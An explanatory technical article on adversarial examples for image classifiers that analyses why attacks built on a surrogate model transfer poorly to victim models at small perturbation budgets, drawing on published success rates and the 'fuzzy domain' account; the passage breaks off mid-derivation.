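# Why adversarial examples fool surrogate models far more often than victim models at small perturbation budgets

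## Surrogates, victims and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice. An attacker with full access to a model can compute the change from the model's parameters. An attacker without that access can build the example on a different model, the surrogate, and then try it on the model they want to fool, the victim. If the example fools the victim too, it has transferred. Transfer happens often enough to be a security problem, but it also often fails, especially when the change is small.

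### What the classifier computes

*Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph that an image classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add a faint pattern, scaled by a factor of 0.005, the photograph looks the same, but the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

Suppose the classifier is ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and that it takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The photograph is then a list $x$ of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1, with the correct label $y$ = pig. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$. For ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, $C$ is 1,000. A function named softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

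$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c}}$$

The model's answer, $f(x)$, is the class with the largest logit, which is also the class with the largest $p_i$. People read the $p_i$ as confidence, but a model that outputs 99% need not be right 99% of the time, as the airliner example shows.

The cross-entropy loss, $L(x, y) = -\log p_y$, measures how badly the model does on the correct label. When the model assigns pig a probability of 91%, the loss is about 0.09. Once it assigns airliner 99%, pig has at most 1% and the loss is at least 4.6.

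The decision boundary consists of the inputs where two classes tie for the largest logit. It divides the space of possible images into regions, each with one answer, and an adversarial example lies across the boundary from the original photograph. A high loss usually means a wrong answer, but not always. If $p_y$ is above one half, the answer must be right, and if it is below 1/1,000, the answer must be wrong. In between, the answer depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other 999 classes. Attacks mostly optimize the loss anyway, because it changes gradually as the image changes, while the answer changes abruptly.

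To raise the loss, an attacker needs the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each colour value, that together give the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in one backward pass through the network. An attack then changes the image to raise the loss while keeping the parameters fixed, whereas training changes the parameters to lower the loss while keeping the images fixed. The backward pass requires the network's parameters, which an outsider doesn't have.

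### The budget

With no limit on the change, an attacker could simply paste in a photograph of an airliner. So attacks come with a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, a cap on the size of the perturbation $\delta = x^{adv} - x$. Size can mean several things, and two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is the smallest step a file can record. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivates the ℓ∞ limit by arguing that a classifier should ignore changes finer than the file's precision, because they carry no information. At a budget of 4/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. At 8/255 the range is 112 to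 128, and at 16/255 it is 104 to 136, or about 6% of the full scale in either direction. All 150,528 values can change by the full budget at once.

An ℓ2 budget instead limits the total size of the change, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot and leave the others alone. The two scales are easy to confuse. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, point out that if every one of $N$ values moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, the ℓ∞ norm is $\varepsilon$ but the ℓ2 norm is $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. For the pig photograph, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 388, so a change of 4/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. An ℓ2 budget is therefore hard to interpret without the image size. Most work on transfer uses ℓ∞.

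Researchers do not agree on which budgets count as small. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) describes 4/255 as conservative and 8/255 as aggressive and slightly perceptible, whereas Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzziness-tuned*, give 8/255 as their example of low attack strength. The difference is partly due to habit, since transfer researchers have long tested at 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) still treats 16/255 as the common protocol, though its own primary budget is smaller.

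### Building the example

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Every colour value moves by the full budget, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. The reason for discarding the size of each slope is that, close to $x$, the loss is roughly linear: the perturbation raises it by about $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g_i$ are the entries of the input gradient. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$, the best choice is $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$, and the gain is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. That sum has 150,528 terms. Each may be tiny, but they all push the same way, which is how a change of 1% or 2% per pixel can turn a pig into an airliner. (Under an ℓ2 budget the best step is along the gradient itself, $\varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$.)

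The linear picture gets worse as the image moves away from $x$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. A typical run takes ten steps of 2/255 from a random starting point inside the budget. Researchers studying transfer often start from the clean image instead and call the method I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM. Iteration makes the attack more effective against the model whose gradients the attacker uses. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3, another image classifier, at 16/255, one step fooled it on 72.3% of images and ten steps fooled it on all of them. They also proposed MI-FGSM, a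 variant with momentum that steps along a running sum of past gradients so that the direction changes less from one step to the next.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well PGD finds the worst perturbation within the budget by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses for any one image were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. This conjecture is about the model under attack and doesn't address how the same images affect a second model.

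The attacks described so far are untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer $y^*$, such as airliner. It uses the same method with the sign reversed, so each step aims to lower the loss $L(x, y^*)$ on the chosen class. Targeted examples are harder to transfer because the victim has to make the same mistake as the surrogate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, allows untargeted attacks 10 steps and targeted ones 300.

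### Counting successes

Let $f_s$ be the surrogate, $f_v$ the victim, and $x_1^{adv}, \dots, x_n^{adv}$ the examples that an attacker builds on the surrogate within budget $\varepsilon$. The surrogate success rate and the victim success rate are

$$S_s(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f_s(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i] \qquad\qquad S_v(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f_v(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i]$$

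where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The gap is $S_s(\varepsilon) - S_v(\varepsilon)$, in percentage points.

Wang and colleagues score attacks on the victim with this formula, but published success rates are not all calculated the same way. An image that the victim misclassifies before the attack will usually count as a success, which inflates the attack's success rate. Dong and colleagues avoid this by testing only on 1,000 images that all their models classify correctly. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Liu and Wang, 2025) counts a success whenever the victim's answer changes, even if the original answer was wrong.

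*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure that differs more, the "fooling rate", which is the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 examples fool the surrogate, that 450 of those 900 also fool the victim, and that 20 of the remaining 100 fool only the victim. The victim success rate is 47% and the gap is 43 points, but the fooling rate is 50%. The victim success rate and the fooling rate are equal when every example fools the surrogate, but they can differ at the smallest budgets, where some examples don't.

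### Training against the attack

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss for the current parameters $\theta$. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images, with the loss averaged over images and labels. In practice, training runs PGD on each batch and updates the parameters using the perturbed images. If the inner maximum were exact and the loss were close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the model on such images, whatever method produced it. PGD only approximates that maximum, so a low loss under PGD does not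 guarantee this robustness.

Goodfellow and colleagues had used a version that needed less computation, with half the weight on the loss for clean images and half on the loss for FGSM examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it cut their network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Both schemes compute the examples from the gradients of the model being trained, so the model serves as its own surrogate.

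### How transfer came to light

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also tested whether such examples transfer between networks. They made the examples by searching for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They wrote that the exact perturbation could naturally be an accident of one training run. To check, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, and tested each network on the examples made for the others.

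The first experiment on transfer already showed that adversarial examples fool the surrogate more often than the victim, and that this gap narrows as the perturbation budget grows. Each set of examples fooled its own network every time. On the other two networks it caused errors on 5% to 26% of images, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of about the same strength. The perturbations therefore transferred, though not very well, even between networks with no training images in common. Scaling the same perturbations from an average strength of 0.06 to 0.1, without changing their direction, raised the error rates on the other networks to between 22% and 98%. Random noise at the new strength still caused errors on under 3% of images.

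Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as rare pockets scattered among ordinary images, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this made transfer hard to understand, since two networks would be unlikely to share the same pockets. They proposed that networks behave almost linearly, so the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. A perturbation that points partly along a model's input gradient will fool the model if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, and models that learn the same task end up with similar gradients. To test this, they gave adversarial examples made on a deep network to a shallow linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. With a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues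 claimed that linearity explains a good part of transfer, but not all of it.

Transfer attacks are attractive because the attacker can make an adversarial image without querying the victim. Other attacks on a closed model have to query it repeatedly and use its scores, or at least its answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker downloads or trains a surrogate for a similar task, runs PGD on it for as many steps as they like, and sends the victim only the finished image.

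At small perturbation budgets, an iterative attack fools the surrogate almost every time but the victim far less often, even though the two models share enough weaknesses for some adversarial examples to transfer. *Season* (2026) reports that, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, such an attack fools the victim only about half the time at 8/255.

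## How large the gap is at each budget

### ImageNet at 8/255 and 16/255

In 2023 Yang and colleagues studied the gap by attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a range of budgets. They plotted the attack's success rate on the surrogate and its average success rate over five victims. As the budget grows, the surrogate's rate rises quickly to 100%, while the victims' average approaches 100% slowly.

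At 16/255, the gap was about 30 points with MI-FGSM, a momentum-based attack, and about 11 points with two attacks that build on it, VMI-FGSM and SINI-FGSM. At 8/255, those two attacks left a gap of about 35 points, about three times as large. VMI-FGSM, the "variance-tuned" version, also computes the gradient at 20 random points near the current image and uses the difference between those gradients and the current image's gradient to steady the next step. SINI-FGSM averages the gradient over five copies of the image with differently scaled pixel values, and computes it slightly ahead of the current image in the direction of the momentum.

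Yang and colleagues also give 32 points as the smallest gap on ImageNet. That figure seems to come from a different attack, the skip gradient method (SGM), which takes more of the gradient from the shortcuts that let a signal bypass blocks of layers in a ResNet. At 8/255, SGM examples built on ResNet-50 fooled the surrogate on 99.7% of images and the victims on 67.7%. VMI-FGSM examples built on the same surrogate fooled it on 99.9% and the victims on 65.2%, which matches the 35-point figure. Across the eleven combinations of attack and surrogate they tried at this budget, the gap ranged from 32 to 48 points. Their own remedy, which assumes that examples stop in a region that only the surrogate misclassifies, still left a gap of at least 29 points.

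The success rates behind these averages vary widely between victims. SINI-FGSM examples built on VGG16 fooled VGG19, a slightly deeper network of the same design, 97.6% of the time, but fooled ResNet-152 only 35.6% of the time. The gap is therefore 2 points for VGG19 and 64 for ResNet-152, at the same budget and with the same images. None of the unmodified attacks succeeded more than 17% of the time against an Inception-ResNet-v2 that had undergone a form of adversarial training.

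The gap also depends on the data set, and a budget that is small for ImageNet may not be small for CIFAR. At 8/255, the gap was only 9 to 22 points on CIFAR-10, which has tiny photographs in ten classes, and 14 to 31 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues left CIFAR and MNIST out of their comparison of 23 attacks in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022) because they considered transfer on such simple data a solved problem.

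*Season* gives success rates averaged over eight victims for several other surrogates. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised these rates by 14 to 17 percentage points. MI-FGSM, for example, went from 53.2% to 67.7% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, and from 40.8% to 55.6% with GoogLeNet. If the success rate on the surrogate was already close to 100% at 8/255, as it was for Yang and colleagues, the gap narrowed by about the same amount.

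### ImageNet at 4/255

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gives the most detailed figures for a smaller budget. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. The three victims were ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, and ViT-B and Swin-B, two vision transformers (networks that cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate). The researchers ran seven attacks, PGD and six designed for transfer, on 500 photographs that every model classified correctly. The table gives the success rate on the surrogate and the average success rate on the three victims, both in percent, and the gap between them in percentage points.

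| Attack | Surrogate, 4/255 | Victims, 4/255 | Gap, 4/255 | Surrogate, 16/255 | Victims, 16/255 | Gap, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0 | 2.8 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 6.2 | 93.8 |
| FAP | 99.6 | 5.7 | 93.9 | 99.8 | 17.1 | 82.7 |
| P2FA | 94.2 | 5.5 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 30.2 | 69.8 |
| MEF | 100.0 | 8.6 | 91.4 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| AWT | 99.4 | 8.1 | 91.3 | 100.0 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| BFA | 99.8 | 6.9 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 51.4 | 48.6 |
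| OPS | 96.4 | 14.3 | 82.1 | 99.8 | 71.9 | 27.9 |

At 4/255, every gap is above 80 points. At 16/255, the gap ranges from 28 points for OPS, which transforms the input while building the example, to 94 points for PGD. Quadrupling the budget barely helped PGD, so a larger budget closes the gap only if the attack uses it for changes that also affect the victim.

The gap can also shrink because an attack fools the surrogate less often. At 4/255, P2FA fools the victims less often than MEF does, and its gap is smaller only because it also failed on 6% of images on the surrogate. With 500 photographs, each image changes a success rate by 0.2 percentage points. PGD's 1.4% success rate on ViT-B at 4/255 represents seven photographs, so small differences between attacks at this budget mean little.

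### Same budget, different laboratories

PGD's gap of 94 points at 16/255 is hard to reconcile with the 30 points that Yang and colleagues found for MI-FGSM. Momentum explains only some of the difference. Liu and Wang ran MI-FGSM at 16/255 on a ResNet-50 surrogate and fooled the surrogate on 94.9% of images, DenseNet-121 on 45.9% and a vision transformer on 10.5%. The average across their eight undefended victims was 28%, a gap of 67 points. *Season* reports 65.8% for the same attack, surrogate architecture and budget.

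The choice of victims accounts for part of this, since half of Liu and Wang's eight victims were transformers and Yang and colleagues tested none. But the results differ even for the same victim. VMI-FGSM examples built on ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 50.2% of the time at 8/255 in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and 54.4% of the time at 16/255 in Liu and Wang's. Liu and Wang needed twice the budget for about the same result, even though they counted any change of answer as a success, which should have raised their figure. The weights probably differed, since "ResNet-50" names an architecture that people have trained in many ways. So a gap measured in one laboratory is a poor guide to the gap in another, even when the budget and model names match.

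The best recent attacks nearly close the gap at 16/255. Liu and Wang's LI-Boost averages the gradient over copies of the perturbation shifted by a few pixels. Combined with an attack called SID, it fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.7% of images and the eight victims on 93.5% on average, a gap of 6 points. Liu and Wang also tested budgets from 4/255 to 14/255, with MI-FGSM as the base attack. LI-Boost helped less at smaller budgets. In the middle of the range, adding it helped about as much as raising the budget by 2/255. For example, MI-FGSM with LI-Boost at 8/255 beat plain MI-FGSM at 10/255.

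### Why the gap is also small at tiny budgets

At a budget of zero, the attacker can't change the photograph, so both success rates are zero if both models classify the original correctly. At the largest possible budget, the attacker can replace the whole photograph, and both rates can reach 100%. So the gap has to open and then close between these two budgets.

Suppose that, for each image, the attack picks one direction and the budget only determines how far to go. Let $r_s$ be the surrogate's crossing budget, the smallest budget at which a perturbation in that direction changes the surrogate's answer, and let $r_v$ be the victim's. If neither model returns to the right answer further along, then

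$$S_s(\varepsilon) = \Pr[r_s \le \varepsilon] \qquad\qquad S_v(\varepsilon) = \Pr[r_v \le \varepsilon]$$

$$S_s(\varepsilon) - S_v(\varepsilon) = \Pr[r_s \le \varepsilon < r_v] - \Pr[r_v \le \varepsilon < r_s]$$

The last term is usually small, because the attack chose the direction to make $r_s$ small and knew nothing about $r_v$. The gap is then roughly the share of images whose examples have crossed the surrogate's boundary but not yet the victim's. If most surrogates' crossing budgets were below 1/255 and most victims' were around 12/255, the gap would be close to zero at 0.1/255, close to 100 points at 4/255 and small again at 32/255. (Iterative attacks choose a new direction at each budget, so for them this is only an approximation.)

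For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gap opens before the budget reaches 4/255, at which all seven attacks in the table already fool the surrogate at least 94% of the time. Li and Merkel (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks using Switching Power Information*, tested smaller budgets on MNIST. Their victim had a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, and they trained a surrogate of the same shape to reproduce its answers. They then attacked the victim with two sets of FGSM examples, one built on the victim and one on the surrogate. Below a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, neither set noticeably lowered the victim's accuracy. Above it both did, and as the budget grew, the surrogate's examples came to lower accuracy nearly as much as the victim's own. Because both sets were tested on the victim, the difference between them isn't quite the gap between surrogate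 and victim, but it starts small for the same reason, which is that the perturbations are too weak to fool anything.

Adversarially trained models are still at this early stage at 4/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities* tested four such models at that budget. PGD examples built on a model fooled that model on 30% of images on average, and examples built on one of the other three fooled it on 5.8%. At 16/255 the averages were 85% and 37%. The gap between the two rates doubled, from 24 points to about 48, while transfer became about six times as common.

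### Exceptions

The gap can be small at 4/255 even when both success rates are high. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also covers purifiers, programs meant to remove perturbations from an image before it is classified. The researchers built examples on a fast diffusion purifier followed by a ResNet-50, then tested them on the same ResNet-50 behind eight other purifiers and with no purifier. The average success rate was 80.4% at 4/255, 98.8% at 8/255 and 100% at 16/255. Because the surrogate rate cannot exceed 100%, the gap at 4/255 was at most 20 points.

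Sharing a classifier doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples transfer between these systems, even though they all end in the same one and the attacker has its weights. When the surrogate's purifier was a simple averaging filter, the examples fooled the system with DiffPure, a much stronger purifier, only 7.4% of the time.

One study of medical imaging is a stranger exception. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on seven models, using microscope images of tissue, photographs of skin, retinal images and chest X-rays. When they raised the budget sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rates barely changed. For convolutional networks, the surrogate rate stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% and the victim rate between 75.5% and 79.0%. For transformers, the surrogate rate stayed between 99.5% and 100% and the victim rate between 91.4% and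 92.8%. Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success has little to do with perturbation size.

The gap may reflect errors the models made before any attack. Curl and colleagues used models with weights trained on ImageNet and did not train them further on medical images. ImageNet has no classes for tissue types or stages of eye disease, so these models could not have learned the correct labels. A model that guesses evenly among nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time without an attack. The researchers attacked the entire test sets, including images the models already got wrong, and then counted the share of wrong answers.

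Let $c$ be the victim's error rate on unperturbed images, and $t$ the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. If wrong answers stay wrong, the measured victim success rate is

$$S_v = c + (1 - c)\,t$$

Suppose $c$, the error rate at a budget of zero, were 75%. A measured rate of 75.5% would then mean that the attack succeeded on 2% of the images the model classifies correctly without it, and 79.0% would mean 16%. An increase from 2% to 16% between budgets of 2/255 and 32/255 would not be unusual compared with the ImageNet results. The 75% is only an illustration, and measuring the error rate at a budget of zero would give the actual value.

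Two other results fit this account. On the victims, all six attacks that used a single surrogate, including one-step FGSM, had average success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, whereas on ImageNet the choice of attack can change the victim rate by more than 60 points. On the chest X-rays, attacks on the transformers had a success rate of 100% whether the transformers were surrogates or victims, as would happen if their answers never matched the labels. The seventh attack, which combined several surrogates, reached 92.3% on the victims, but it used the gradients of all the models in a family and was then tested on models from that family, so the victim's own gradients had apparently been used to build the examples.

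Another possible explanation is that these models are so fragile on unfamiliar images that a perturbation of 2/255 is enough to fool them. This could explain why the surrogate rate starts near 100%, but it explains the convolutional victims' results less well. About a fifth of the images would have to fail to fool those victims even at 32/255, where the perturbation is clearly visible, while nearly all the others fooled them at 2/255.

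### Whether large budgets only damage the image

For most attacks on ImageNet, the gap narrows as the budget grows, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* questions whether the narrowing reflects real transfer. At 16/255, a perturbation can be clearly visible and may just degrade the image, so that many models make more mistakes even if they share no particular weakness. The researchers therefore treat 4/255 as their main budget and offer two tests at 16/255.

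Targeted attacks succeed only when the classifier gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose. Damaging a photograph may cause some wrong answer, but it is unlikely to cause that particular one. At 16/255, OPS succeeded on the surrogate every time and on the victims 11.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% on the victims when any wrong answer counted. PGD succeeded 99.4% of the time on the surrogate and never on the victims, and no attack other than OPS exceeded 1.6% on the victims. At 4/255, OPS still succeeded 95% of the time on the surrogate, but only 0.3% of the time on the victims.

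These figures are weaker evidence for damage than they look. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a victim that gave wrong answers at random would give the chosen one about 0.1% of the time. OPS produced the chosen answer more than a hundred times as often, reaching 20.2% on ConvNeXt-B, which damage alone can't plausibly explain. Several of the other attacks often failed even on the surrogate, where AWT produced the chosen answer on 13.6% of images and BFA on 27.0%. The test also has a more basic problem, because two models can share a weakness without making the same mistake. Both may stop recognizing a pig when the image is perturbed in a certain direction, but one may then answer "airliner" and the other "hippopotamus".

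The other test kept the attack (PGD) and the budget (16/255) the same but replaced the ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with an adversarially trained Swin-B. The examples made on the Swin-B fooled four ordinary victims 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for those made on the ResNet-50. They fooled the Swin-B itself 92.4% of the time, so the gap fell from 94 points to 14. The researchers take this as a sign that the usual test at 16/255 can overstate transfer, because the result depends so much on the surrogate.

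But the same comparison is evidence against the simplest damage account, in which a perturbation of this size is enough to ruin a photograph. Both sets of examples had the same limit of 16/255 per colour value, yet the victims still classified about 94% of the examples from the ordinary ResNet-50 correctly. The perturbation's pattern must therefore matter as well as its size.

A defender of the damage account could answer that the two patterns are not equally destructive. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with the same ℓ∞ limit differ greatly in how visible their perturbations are, and that every transfer attack they tested was easier to see than PGD. Part of the reason may be how the steps add up. If an attack takes ten steps of one tenth of the budget each, a colour value reaches the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Momentum keeps the steps going in the same direction,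 so it probably uses more of the budget. An attack that transfers better at 16/255 may therefore be changing the image more than other attacks with the same limit.

Subtracting each perturbation from the photograph instead of adding it could separate the two accounts, since the distortion would have the same size and texture but the opposite direction. Victims should make about as many mistakes as before if the damage account is right, and far fewer if they share a harmful direction with the surrogate. Testing people on the same images would also help. If people still recognize the pig easily and most classifiers don't, then the classifiers share a real failure, even if we call the perturbation "damage".

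### How the counting rules change the figures

Clean errors (mistakes on unperturbed images) inflate the victim's error rate, so they make the gap look smaller when the surrogate's rate is 100%. If a victim misclassifies 20% of clean images and an attack fools it on 10% of the rest, the measured victim rate is 28% and the gap is 72 points. On the images that the victim classifies correctly when unperturbed, the gap is 90 points.

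Yang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and *Shared Vulnerabilities* all keep only images that every model classifies correctly, as Dong and colleagues do. An image that four or eight models all classify correctly is probably further from their decision boundaries than a typical image, so it is harder to make them misclassify it. The rule should therefore lower the attack's success rate on victims more than on surrogates, where the rate stays near 100%. Each added model makes the rule stricter, so the same attack on the same pair of models can show a larger gap in a study that compares more models.

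Li and Merkel kept all the images and divided the victim's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. If a victim's accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, its relative accuracy is 50%. This corrects for errors on clean images without favouring easy ones, as long as perturbations rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one. Liu and Wang count every changed answer as a success for the attacker, including these accidental corrections.

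The success rate also depends on how wrong an answer must be to count as a success. Liu and Wang tested their MI-FGSM examples on three commercial image-recognition services. The average success rate was 55.4% based on the top answer alone and 26.7% under a stricter criterion that considers the top five.

*Shared Vulnerabilities* adds another correction for victims that are hard to fool at all. It divides the victim success rate by the victim's white-box rate, which is the success rate of the same attack when the examples are built on the victim itself. This changes almost nothing for ordinary models, whose white-box rate is close to 100%, but it can change a lot for adversarially trained models. PGD examples from one such model, Swin-B, fooled another, ViT-B, on 13.6% of images at 4/255. PGD fooled that ViT-B only 42.0% of the time even with full access, so the corrected rate is 32%. The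 corrected rate is a reasonable measure of how much an attacker loses by not having the victim's parameters, but it overstates how often the victim will fail.

The corrected figure also depends on how well the attack works with full access to the victim model. At 4/255, examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images with PGD and 0.6% with P2FA. With full access to the adversarially trained model, PGD fooled it on 32.2% of images and P2FA on only 2.0%. Dividing each attack's transfer rate by its full-access rate gives about 1% for PGD and 30% for P2FA. These figures differ almost entirely because P2FA is a bad attack on the adversarially trained model.

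## The view that examples stop in a region only the surrogate misclassifies

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to a region they call the fuzzy domain, which contains images that the surrogate misclassifies but the victim still classifies correctly. With a small budget, an attacker can push a photograph into this region but often can't push it past the region to where both models are wrong. A larger budget gets more examples past the region, which would explain why the gap narrows.

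### The distance between two boundaries

This account requires the two models' decision boundaries to lie at different distances from the photograph. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured these distances in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They searched along a line from each input to find each model's crossing budget in that direction, measured in the ℓ2 norm. The distance between the surrogate's and victim's boundaries is the difference between their crossing budgets, $|r_s - r_v|$.

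Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST digits and DREBIN, a collection of malicious and harmless Android apps, to compare three kinds of model: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a fully connected neural network. For most pairs of models, the two models' decision boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to either of them. This held in adversarial directions, in directions towards a real example of another class, and in random directions. However, when the support vector machine was the surrogate, the boundaries were much farther apart in its adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to how their implementation handles multiple classes.

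For two neural networks on MNIST, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the victim's boundary was another 0.32 from it. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, 1.64 is a change of about 15/255 per pixel, and the combined distance of 1.96 is about 18/255. A perturbation between those lengths would typically fool the surrogate and could leave the victim unaffected. Tramèr and colleagues used perturbations of length 5, well past both boundaries. Adversarially training the victim increased the distance between the boundaries only to 0.63.

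Other experiments by Tramèr and colleagues support the view more directly. One attack searched a small region where the surrogate is exactly linear for a perturbation that just satisfied the condition for an error. This attack can find smaller perturbations than a single gradient step of fixed length, but only 17% of its successful examples transferred, compared with 95% for the gradient step. They also sampled random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by several adversarial directions. For one pair of fully connected networks, these fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, they fooled the surrogate 80% of the time and the victim 63%. So at least 10% of the samples for the first pair, and at least 17% for the second, were in regions that only the surrogate misclassified.

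The region therefore exists, but on MNIST it is narrow. A perturbation that just fools the surrogate would need to be only about a fifth longer, on average, to fool the victim too. On ImageNet the region appears much wider. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD always fooled the surrogate at 4/255 but rarely fooled the victims even at 16/255. If PGD had kept the same direction at both budgets, the victim's crossing budget would have been more than four times the surrogate's for most images. The comparison is rough because PGD recomputes its direction, but a region that wide suggests that many of these perturbations were not heading toward the victim's boundary and would not have fooled the victim with a little more budget.

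### Fuzziness and its thresholds

The fuzzy domain also has a formal definition, and it is a different one. Yang and colleagues define the fuzziness of an example $\hat{x}$ as $\hat{z}_o$, the surrogate's logit for the true class. They then choose two thresholds, $z^+$ and $z^-$, and divide the domain into two parts:

$$\mathbb{F}^+(x) = \{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{B}(x, \varepsilon) : \hat{z}_o < z^+\} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{F}^-(x) = \{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{B}(x, \varepsilon) : \hat{z}_o > z^-\}$$

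$\mathcal{B}(x, \varepsilon)$ is the set of images within the budget. $\mathbb{F}^-$ is the underfitting part, where the attack has not lowered the true-class logit enough, and $\mathbb{F}^+$ is the overfitting part, where it has lowered the logit too much. Examples that transfer should lie between the thresholds.

On this view, an attack succeeds by damaging the features a model needs to recognize the true class, and the surrogate's logit for that class measures the damage. Up to a point, more damage on the surrogate should mean more damage on the victim. Beyond that point, the attack exploits details of the surrogate's structure that the victim doesn't share, so lowering the logit further no longer helps fool the victim and may hurt.

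This claim is more interesting than the geometric one because an attacker could use it. The attacker can't see the victim's boundary but can always read the surrogate's logit, and if the claim were true, could stop the attack when the logit reached the right value.

### Scaling the logits

The proposed remedy changes the logits before they enter the softmax. It multiplies the true-class logit by a number $K$ (confidence scaling) and then divides all the logits by a number $T$ (temperature scaling). The attack maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss on the result:

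$$L = -\log \frac{e^{K z_o / T}}{e^{K z_o / T} + \sum_{i \neq o} e^{z_i / T}}$$

With $K = T = 1$ this is the ordinary loss. Confidence scaling is meant to get examples out of the underfitting part, and temperature scaling to keep them out of the overfitting part.

To see what $K$ does, write $p_o$ and $p_i$ for the probabilities after scaling and differentiate:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_o} = -\frac{K}{T}(1 - p_o) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{p_i}{T} \quad (i \neq o)$$

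By the chain rule, these are the weights with which each logit's own input gradient enters the attack's direction. The wrong-class probabilities add up to $1 - p_o$, so the share of the total weight that goes to lowering the true-class logit is

$$\frac{K(1 - p_o)/T}{K(1 - p_o)/T + (1 - p_o)/T} = \frac{K}{K + 1}$$

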